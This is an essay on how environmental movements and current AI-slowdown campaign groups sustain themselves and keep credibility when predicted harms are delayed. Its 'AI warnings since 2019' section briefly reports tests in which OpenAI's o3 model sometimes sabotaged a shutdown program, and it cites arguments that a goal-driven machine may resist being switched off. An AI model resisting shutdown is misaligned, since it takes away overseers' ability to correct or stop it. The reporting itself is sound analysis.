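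The first version of the bill covered wild areas in national forests, parks, wildlife refuges and Indian reservations, and created a council to oversee them. Timber, mining and ranching interests objected that it would lock up useful land for the few people with the time and strength to hike there. The Forest Service and the Park Service did not want to lose control over their land. Zahniser and his allies dropped the council and the reservations from the bill and kept rewriting it. By the usual count, it went through 66 drafts and 18 hearings.

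The Senate passed a version of the wilderness bill by 78 to 8 in September 1961, but Wayne Aspinall, the Colorado Democrat who chaired the House Interior Committee and had supported the Echo Park dam, blocked it. After the Senate passed the bill again in April 1963, by 73 to 12, Aspinall negotiated terms that let miners stake new claims in wilderness areas until the end of 1983, let ranchers keep grazing livestock where they already did, and let the president approve reservoirs. He also won a commission to review public land laws. His most important condition was that Congress would have to pass a new law for each wilderness area it added.

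The House approved the bill in July 1964 with one vote against, and President Johnson signed it on 3 September. Zahniser had died that May, days after testifying at the last hearing.

The Wilderness Act immediately protected 9.1 million acres, far less than its supporters had hoped. Adding more land required separate laws, which they saw as a serious loss, but this gave local groups hundreds of smaller campaigns to run. People who wanted to protect a particular forest had to draw its boundaries, find witnesses and persuade their own member of Congress. SANE, by contrast, had lost most of its donations after the test-ban treaty because its supporters thought the job was done. The wilderness system now covers more than 111 million acres, about half of them in Alaska.

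No disaster forced Congress to act on wilderness. Political conditions improved when Democrats gained many seats in 1958 and President Kennedy endorsed the bill in 1961. Zahniser could not have predicted either event in 1956. His main contribution was to keep an acceptable bill available until Aspinall was ready to bargain.

### From Donora to the Clean Air Act

Women's clubs in Pittsburgh, St. Louis and other industrial cities campaigned against coal smoke from the 1890s, but cities rarely enforced the rules they passed. Air pollution caused many disasters. In one, in late November 1939, smoke made St. Louis so dark that drivers needed headlights at midday. Within five months the city required people to burn cleaner coal or use equipment that produced less smoke.

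In late October 1948 a layer of warm air trapped fumes from a zinc works and a steel mill over Donora, a Pennsylvania town of about 14,000 people. Twenty people died within days, and nearly 6,000 became ill. The zinc works did not shut down until the fifth day. Federal investigators blamed a mixture of pollutants and unusual weather, and did not single out one chemical as the cause. The company, which many residents depended on for their jobs, called the disaster an act of God.

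Donora made air pollution a national issue but did not produce a strong national law. In 1955 Congress provided $5 million a year, mainly for research, and left pollution control to states and cities. The Clean Air Act of 1963 allowed federal officials to act on pollution that crossed state lines, but only after a slow series of conferences and hearings. A law in the table that came after an event was not necessarily a result of it.

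| Event | Harm | Law that came next |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis smoke, 1939 | Darkness at midday | City smoke law, 1940 |
| Donora smog, 1948 | 20 deaths | Federal research law, 1955 |
| London smog, 1952 | At least 4,000 deaths | British Clean Air Act, 1956 |
| River fire in Cleveland, 1952 | More than $1 million in damage | No national law |
| New York smog, 1966 | About 170 deaths | Limited federal law, 1967 |
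| Oil spill off Santa Barbara, 1969 | About 3 million gallons of oil | National Environmental Policy Act, signed January 1970 |
| River fire in Cleveland, 1969 | About $50,000 in damage | Clean Water Act, 1972 |

The pattern depended less on the amount of harm than on whether a government had a remedy it could adopt. St. Louis acted quickly after a few dark days because its smoke commissioner, Raymond Tucker, already had a plan and one city council could adopt it. London's smog killed far more people than Donora's, but it also had a clear source in household coal fires and a practical remedy in smokeless fuel. After Donora, scientists disagreed about the cause, and Congress still saw smoke as a local nuisance.

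The 1952 and 1969 fires on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River are the best comparison, because the 1969 fire was smaller but became famous. National magazines were looking for environmental stories by then, and *Time* illustrated its report on the 1969 fire with a photograph from 1952.

Politicians were also competing over the environment by then. President Nixon wanted to take the issue from Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat who was likely to run against him in 1972. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. In May, researchers working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused Muskie of being too soft on polluters, and he strengthened his bill in response.

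The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed the Senate by 73 to 0, and Nixon signed it on 31 December. It required national limits on common pollutants, ordered carmakers to cut their main emissions by 90 per cent in about five years, and let citizens sue. Carmakers said they lacked the technology, and Congress and regulators later postponed the deadlines. The earlier, weaker laws had also been useful, because they funded research that helped officials set the new limits.

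### Did Americans simply become richer?

The historian Samuel Hays argued that environmental politics grew out of changes in American life after 1945. As people became richer and better educated and had more free time, they wanted clean air and attractive places to visit, just as they wanted better houses. On this view, Congress would have protected wilderness and cleaned the air even if the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had closed in the 1930s.

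Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Income per person, after inflation, rose by more than half between 1950 and 1970. Visits to national parks rose from about 33 million to more than 170 million, although the number of parks also grew. The Sierra Club had organised trips for half a century before its membership grew rapidly, reaching more than 100,000 by 1970. Its methods had not changed enough to explain that growth.

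Incomes cannot explain why Congress saved Echo Park but approved a dam at Glen Canyon in the same law, since the public was equally rich in both cases. The difference was that Echo Park had a group of people who knew it well and legal protection that predated the fight. Nor can incomes explain why Britain, a poorer country, passed a serious air pollution law 14 years before the United States, or why St. Louis acted on air pollution during the Depression.

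Rising incomes probably explain why many more Americans were willing to listen to environmentalists by the 1960s, but long-lived organisations had more influence over what those people asked for. The Wilderness Act is the clearest example, because few voters would have demanded a legal definition of wilderness if Zahniser had not spent years writing one.

The air pollution law is harder to credit to persistence. No national organisation had campaigned for clean air through years of little success, as the Wilderness Society had for wilderness. The Sierra Club had concentrated on land, although in 1968 it helped publish Paul Ehrlich's mistaken forecasts of mass famine. Local campaigners, public health officials and a few members of Congress had kept working on smoke, but most of the pressure in 1970 came from new groups and a newly alarmed public. Voters could see and smell dirty air, so the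 cause depended less on a small group continuing to campaign for it.

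## Keeping AI campaign networks alive

Hiking trips kept the Sierra Club going through its quiet decades, and a forester's bequest did the same for the Wilderness Society. Most groups campaigning to slow AI have no comparable support. Nearly all were founded in 2023 or later, and in mid-2026, shortly before AI company leaders called for a slower pace, some of the best known were months from running out of money.

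### Sustaining organisations

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Founded in 2000, it spent most of its history researching how to control advanced AI and now develops proposals for governing it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters of 2023 and 2025, was founded in 2014. It spent $17 million in 2024, according to Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group PauseAI. It also gives grants to other campaigners. Neither needs a mass membership to keep going.

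ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), concentrates on briefing politicians. Its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's, but its leaders want far more. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) estimates that $50 million a year would give ControlAI a real chance of winning the ban within a few years. One reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that its only support for the 10 per cent was an admission in a footnote that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling.

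### Mobilising organisations

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group, and only a handful of people came to its first protest. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They say PauseAI did this on less than $600,000 in three years. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* reports €715,000 in donations by December 2025, but both figures could be right if PauseAI had not spent all the money.

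At first about twenty people shared the leadership, and a different mix of them attended each meeting. Since a change of leadership in December 2025, a small paid team has run the organisation and reported to a board. National groups adopt a charter and choose most of their own activities, but the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name.

PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, so it could probably keep going if the central office closed. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and the central organisation paid for all of it until 2026. Miller, who runs the British group, then had to look for other donors and at first raised about £5,000. The British group was closer to the position of the Emergency Peace Campaign's chapters in the 1930s, which closed when their headquarters did.

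PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, has three employees. It says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers. The nuclear freeze campaign was far larger, with 25 national staff for about 1,800 chapters, but it had fewer staff per local group.

Irreplaceable lists 18 partners in the "Freeze AI Now" walkout, including the union National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and the consumer group Public Citizen. PauseAI, ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are not among them. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for recruiting supporters, 2027 for agreeing on a federal programme, 2028 for pressing election candidates and 2029 for passing a law.

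Stop AI is a much smaller group in the San Francisco area whose members have blocked the entrances of AI companies and accepted arrest. It is separate from Stop the AI Race, one of Irreplaceable's partners.

### Employees, academics and officials

Some useful connections do not depend on any campaign group. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter could organise another letter without an office or a budget. PauseAI's German group persuaded 152 professors to call for "red lines", meaning limits that no AI developer may cross. Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed joint warnings through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the nearest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences.

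Like the atomic scientists, most of these people have careers that will continue whether or not the campaign does. But company employees depend on the firms they want to slow down, and if they resign in protest they lose their access to new systems. Experts may also avoid campaign groups to seem impartial. Fournes says Yoshua Bengio keeps some distance from PauseAI for this reason.

### Which groups are most exposed

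Edwards and Marullo's risk factors for peace groups are a rough guide to which AI groups might close. In *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, Kim (2012) followed 177 local environmental groups and found that 35 of them, about 20 per cent, had become inactive within seven years. The earlier surveys found that a slightly larger share of peace groups was lost in only four years, perhaps because the Cold War had ended, whereas pollution was still a problem.

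Hiring staff does not necessarily help a group survive. Kim notes that small local peace groups with a moderate level of professional organisation closed more often than those run entirely by volunteers. A likely reason is that the more professional groups had salaries to pay and no dependable income. PauseAI UK and PauseAI US are in a similar position.

The table applies Edwards and Marullo's risk factors to the AI groups. A question mark means there is too little public evidence to judge.

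| Group | Too little money or structure | Few funders | Narrow focus | Discrediting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | High: expected to run out of money in October 2026 | High | High | Some: reporters' questions after an attack on Sam Altman |
| PauseAI US | High: three staff | High | High | Some: the same questions, and public quarrels |
| ControlAI | Low | ? | High | Low |
| Future of Life Institute | Low | High: one very large gift | Low | Low |
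| MIRI | Low: has lasted since 2000 | ? | High | Low |
| Stop AI | ? | ? | High | High: a co-founder renounced non-violence |
| Freeze AI coalition | Some: new, but its partners have staff | ? | Low | Some: could look partisan |

Dependence on a few funders is the most widespread weakness that can be documented. Much of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from one donor, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. In May 2026 the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, about 69 per cent of what the group had received from all sources in 2024. Elmore had earlier told supporters, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, that the group had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, would not support it for political reasons. The new grant gave the group a large funder but also made it more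 dependent on a single institution.

PauseAI's leaders estimated that the organisation needed $300,000 a year just to survive. They wanted about $1 million, partly to hire a fundraiser so that they would never again be "one grant away from closing". The organisation was still active after October. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended PauseAI's London rally on 21 November, roughly three times as many as had marched in February.

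### A small core or a mass membership

ControlAI's results in Britain are the best argument for keeping a small professional staff at the core of a campaign. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement on superintelligence, most of them after meetings with its staff. ControlAI's British subscribers had also sent more than 10,000 emails, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that these produced only five to ten of the signatures. A small staff also costs less than a mass movement and is harder for newcomers to divert from its goals.

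Governments can also act without public pressure. One PauseAI supporter pointed out that the American administration had banned Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 although no visible movement was calling for a ban. On this view, a few people with access to the White House could achieve more than thousands of letter-writers.

Fournes replied that if one executive acts overnight without public support, another can undo it. Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting rule supports this. Members also matter when a politician agrees with campaigners but is afraid to act. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, said she shared the group's view but needed to see more public support.

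Politicians also risk little by signing a statement. American state legislators endorsed world federation in the 1940s and withdrew their support as soon as it became embarrassing. ControlAI has shown that briefings can win signatures, but nobody has yet tested whether the signatories would vote for a ban that large companies opposed. To win a contested vote, campaigners would probably need the support of many voters, though they would not have to keep all of them active in the years before it. ControlAI's mailing list of more than 200,000 people is one way to stay in touch with supporters who are usually inactive.

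### Unions and data-centre opponents

A broad coalition can do things that no AI group could do alone. In June 2026, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a joint letter against the proposal to override state AI laws. The signatories included the Center for Biological Diversity and the SEIU, a large service workers' union. Unions collect dues and have other work, so they will still exist if interest in AI fades. Large partners also employ lawyers, who are useful for cases such as the one in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026), in which advocacy groups seek a freeze on the most advanced models.

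Such a coalition can include both left and right. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

The argument for a single demand is that allies may settle for something else. A union might accept protection for its members' jobs, and residents who oppose a data centre may stop campaigning when the company builds it elsewhere, but neither result would slow AI much. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally around a long list of policies, and that a precise demand makes it easier to notice when someone is trying to take the movement over.

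PauseAI already has trouble with this. A director of its Australian group estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. PauseAI organised the February march in London with groups concerned about present-day harms, and one participant complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. The organisation has since run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe. The campaign could attract people who would ignore a warning about superintelligence, but some of them may care only about jobs.

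Coalitions work best in defensive fights, because the partners need to agree only on what they oppose. The groups that defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 had little else in common. Winning a pause would require them to agree on a positive demand and refuse lesser offers, so campaigners who want a pause have good reason to keep their own organisation even when they join a coalition.

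### Working with AI companies

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. They also have money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a few Anthropic employees were among those who gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each to a committee in the Public First network, which Anthropic also backs. Campaigners who refuse to deal with them lose their best witnesses and some of the richest donors on their side.

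Campaigners who keep their distance from AI companies think the companies would use them to get rules that suit the industry. After company leaders called for a slowdown in September, Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quoted the group's director, Evan Greer: "We can’t trust the AI industry to regulate itself." Greer accepted the warnings about danger but wanted strict regulation and penalties for harm already done. Independence can also attract money. One prospective donor thought PauseAI US might be a good choice because Elmore's hostility to Anthropic made it unlikely to receive much money from there.

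Talking to employees and taking company money carry different risks. A group can work with dissenting staff and still oppose legislation their employer backs, but this would be harder if the employer paid the group's salaries. Campaigners who want both access and independence could divide the work, with some groups negotiating and others criticising from outside. That requires the two kinds of group to tolerate each other, which they have not always done.

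### Quarrels and violence

In the replies to da Rui and Fournes, an AI policy advocate complained that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him online for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended. He said she had likened him to a supporter of slavery. An employee of PauseAI US responded that people who join AI companies hear mostly praise, and that someone should tell them the work is morally wrong. The advocate said he would not give money to PauseAI either while it shared a name with Elmore's group. PauseAI can therefore lose donors because of remarks by someone it does not employ.

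Violence could do much more damage. In November 2025 Stop AI said that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The group expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups were facing questions. The questions aren't evidence that either group encouraged the attack, but they show how easily a crime by a stranger can cause problems for a campaign.

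PauseAI's policy is to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence and to refuse to ally with them. Its leaders think a group can recover from such an association only if it acts quickly. SANE's 1960 purge, which targeted people's political beliefs, is a reason to be careful about whom such a policy excludes. A rule against violence or calls for violence is easier to apply fairly than a rule against certain beliefs, and less likely to offend the people who stay.

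Most confrontational protest has been peaceful. Common Dreams (2026) reported that police arrested several students in August at a protest outside OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. On 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Campaigners can reasonably believe that extreme tactics would drive away support and so make a disaster more likely, though opponents could cite the gap as a sign of insincerity.

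### Why some activists stay

There is little direct evidence about burnout among AI campaigners. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a student who has suspended an astrophysics degree to volunteer for PauseAI, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, and cries about it several times a week. Another volunteer left a software job in March 2026 to work for PauseAI full time and found it "super rewarding". Neither had done this long enough to show whether people can sustain such sacrifices.

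Studies of other movements offer more help. In *The Persistent Activist* (1997), the sociologists James Downton and Paul Wehr compared long-term peace activists in Colorado with others who had moved to different causes or dropped out. Those who stayed had usually fitted their jobs and family lives around activism. They had close friends in their groups, thought of peace work as part of who they were, and found ways to deal with burnout before it made them quit. The study was small and relied on people's memories, and those who stayed may exaggerate how well their lives suited activism. But friendship also helped keep the National Woman's Party and the Sierra Club going.

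Conviction alone seems to be a weak predictor even of who will take part. Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who didn't to know other participants and to have organised before. An AI group that recruits by frightening people about extinction may therefore gain many sympathisers but few lasting members unless it also introduces those people to one another.

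Burnout can also come from the way activists treat each other. For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015), Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed Americans who had burned out. Many described a culture of martyrdom in which they felt guilty about looking after themselves. AI campaigns could easily develop the same culture, because a volunteer who expects catastrophe within two years will find it hard to justify taking time off.

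PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, which is too little to live on but may let someone work fewer hours elsewhere. Its German organisation gives local groups ready-made topics and activities and tries to ensure that each can survive its leader's departure. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one attendee of PauseAI US's lobbying conference describes finding the training, shared meetings and protest motivating. None of these groups has published figures on how many volunteers remain after a year, which would be the simplest way to tell whether such measures work.

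### What opponents can spend

Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in hand, according to Longterm Wiki. The amount raised in those six months is more than 200 times what PauseAI says it spent in three years. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that a former aide to President Trump announced a separate $100 million campaign in March to promote the administration's AI policies.

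These sums can mislead. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, AI political groups had raised more than $200 million for 2026, but that total included groups that want stronger regulation. One forecast was that Leading the Future alone would spend $200 million on the midterms, while Stan's later count for all AI super PACs in congressional races was $79 million. Some of the rest may have gone to state races or gone unspent. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that AI had not clearly decided any race by itself.

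Supporters of regulation also have some large donors, as Public First's spending in New York showed. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a smaller super PAC, with $5 million from technology workers and unions. But money for election advertising does not pay for local organisers or legal research, so PauseAI could still close in a year when its allies were spending millions on television.

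Leading the Future also relies on a few donors, whose priorities could change. The companies behind much of the opposition don't depend on donors, because lobbying is an ordinary business expense for them. OpenAI, for example, can keep its new Washington office open as long as it has the revenue.

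## Keeping credibility when predictions fail or harm is delayed

Campaigners who can't match AI companies' spending depend on being believed, which gets harder each year that the disaster they warned about doesn't happen. How much a year without the disaster should count against them depends on what they claimed.

### Forecasts, risks and measurements

A forecast with a deadline is wrong if the predicted event hasn't happened by then. For example, in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

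A statement of risk without a date, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, is a claim that something might happen, so no single year can refute it. Critics can weaken it by showing that some step in the feared chain of events is unlikely, or by pointing to a long quiet period, which makes a high risk less plausible. Advocates also have trouble proving it, because only the disaster itself would be conclusive evidence.

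A report of measured harm describes something that has already happened, such as the build-up of strontium in children's teeth. Other people can repeat the measurement or find a mistake in it, as David Brower did with the government's evaporation figures. A sound measurement stays true even if nothing worse follows. The cause of the harm is often harder to establish. Huck notes that Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in 2026 while its profits soared, but a campaigner who blamed AI would have to show that the bank would have kept those staff without it.

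People often blur these claims. The student volunteer who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years is describing a risk, but with a date attached. Because of the word "could", reaching November 2028 without a catastrophe would not strictly prove her wrong, but many people would still remember her claim as a failed forecast.

### What five quiet years show

Suppose one view puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent, and an observer starts out thinking the two views equally likely. Five years then pass without a disaster.

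If the 10 per cent view is right, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.9, and the chance of getting through five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. On the 1 per cent view, the chance of five safe years is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 0.95. The observer multiplies each result by the starting probability of one half, which gives 0.295 and 0.475, a total of 0.77. After five safe years, the probability that the 10 per cent view is right is 0.295 divided by 0.77, so it has fallen from 50 to about 38 per cent.

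| Quiet years | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 10% | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 1% | Probability that the 10% view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 38% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 13% |

The five quiet years are evidence for the 1 per cent view, because they were more likely if that view was right. They do not refute the warning, because they were still more likely than not if the yearly risk was 10 per cent. The observer's overall estimate of the risk in the next year falls only from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent, which would hardly justify abandoning precautions. The probability of the 10 per cent view would fall below 5 per cent only after 31 quiet years.

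Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade, taken as exactly 10 per cent, comes to about 1 per cent a year. Someone who started out thinking that estimate and no risk at all were equally likely to be right would still give the estimate a 47 per cent chance after ten years without extinction. Such a claim can be true even though opponents can fairly complain that it is almost impossible to test in time.

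The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most people who warn about AI think the risk rises as systems become more capable, so an observer can learn little from quiet years with weaker systems. This is a reasonable defence, but campaigners can abuse it by always claiming that the next system is the dangerous one. To avoid that, they would have to say beforehand which abilities they consider dangerous, and accept that quiet years count more heavily against their warnings once AI has those abilities.

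### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks in 1968, after Brower asked for a book that might influence that year's presidential election. It warned that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death." Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites an estimate that famine killed four to five million people in that decade, mostly because of war. In the half-century after the book appeared, the world's population more than doubled, but the share of people going hungry fell from about one in four to one in ten as farmers adopted better seeds, fertilisers and irrigation.

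Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his scenarios as predictions, and the book did describe them as "just possibilities". But he was less careful on CBS News in 1970, when he said, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come."

The damage went beyond his reputation. Ehrlich was one of many people calling for population control, and governments and international organisations responded with often coercive programmes. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for getting water, electricity or ration cards, and doctors sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns but not this brutality. Opponents of an AI slowdown similarly argue that false alarms do harm, because delay would deprive sick people of treatments.

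### The bet on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they agreed that the loser would pay the change in the total value by 1990, after inflation. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that all five metals became cheaper. The $1,000 collection lost $576 in value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

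Simon was lucky that his bet covered the 1980s. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, worked out who would have won in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of these 98 bets, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. But the periods overlap, so they provide only about ten decades of independent evidence. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, conclude that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had put his collection together carefully.

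Simon's larger argument held up better than these results suggest. Over more than a century, the metals' prices changed little overall, even though annual production grew about 40-fold for copper and about 250-fold for nickel. Prices should have risen if the world had been running out of these metals. The bet was too short to test whether it was, and metal prices had little to do with famine.

Donella Meadows, another environmental writer, quoted Ehrlich as responding, "The bet doesn't mean anything." But he had agreed to the terms, and textbooks and newspaper columnists have repeated the story ever since. AI campaigners who want to make a public bet should first work out how likely they are to lose it even if they are right about the danger.

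### A flood that never came

Psychologists once thought that a failed prediction could make a group recruit harder. Their main evidence was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologists joined the group undercover. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, members who had avoided publicity began eagerly spreading their beliefs. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

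Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly opened papers to show that much of this account is false. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. They had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, published letters in a magazine and planned a book. The group dissolved soon after the date passed, and within a year Martin told an interviewer that she had never really expected saucers to collect her.

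The psychologists had also caused some of what they claimed to observe. Members revered Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he openly doubted Martin's first explanation, went outside, and came back saying his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message saying the group's goodness had saved the world. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

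Kelly also lists later studies of other groups, which generally did not find the same surge in recruiting. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruitment, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after its predicted date passed.

Kelly's evidence is stronger on recruitment than on belief. He infers partly from the silence of Martin and her closest followers that they gave up the prophecy, but they still believed in aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that this belief deepened, and that the book's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. So a small core may keep its general outlook and quietly drop the date, while fewer newcomers join. AI campaigners would be unwise to assume that a missed date will strengthen their movement, although a tiny religious group is weak evidence about a campaign whose arguments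 outsiders can check.

### AI warnings since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. That November it released the whole model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited this as a false alarm ever since. But later systems did cause the harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand sites full of AI-written articles with little human oversight.

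Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* warns that a machine pursuing a goal might resist being switched off because it could not achieve the goal if it were off. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown program during tests. Researchers disagree about why, and the training may simply have rewarded the model for finishing tasks. The tests made the mechanism Russell described more plausible, but they did not show that it would cause a disaster.

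The two well-known appeals of 2023 were mostly about risk and did not set a date for catastrophe. Since then, developers have trained systems far more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. Anyone who thought such systems would probably be disastrous should therefore lower their estimate of the risk. This counts less against the signatories of the pause letter, who had asked for time to make AI safer and had not predicted that GPT-4's immediate successors would kill people.

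Other people also overstated the warnings. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war." The statement was not that strong, and Fisher and Severini point out that experts were deeply divided about the future of AI.

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, expected far too little progress, as did the public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

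| What was forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
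| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

These results are a good answer to the claim that campaigners were taken in by company hype. They are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because they largely reflect one surprise, which is that progress sped up in 2024 and did not slow again as many forecasters expected. Some people who now warn about AI have also overestimated its progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

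### Capability and harm

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on the economy or employment by now. AI's abilities have exceeded forecasts, but the economic disruption that many people fear has not yet appeared in national figures.

Slowdown advocates can explain the gap between AI's high scores on mathematics tests and its effect on society as a delay, since companies take time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Sceptics can reply that those scores were never a good measure of how much AI would change society. Both explanations fit the figures so far. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology has changed societies in the past. Hinton has attributed some of his own concern to being "mildly depressed".

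A campaigner who was right about capability in 2023 has earned some trust about capability in 2027, but the claim that capable AI will escape human control needs its own evidence, such as tests in which systems deceive their operators. Faster progress can even count against a warning. If someone had said that AI that can solve famous mathematical problems would soon destroy humanity, each safe month since September 2026 would make that claim less likely. Those months would have little bearing on a warning about AI that can improve itself without human help.

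### How people respond to false alarms

Most research on false alarms concerns electric shocks or bad weather. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people who expected a shock but did not receive one showed less fear at the next threat of a shock.

In a 2015 study, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Very high and very low rates of false alarm both led to worse decisions, while slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of freezing helped more. They followed the advice more often and made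 better decisions.

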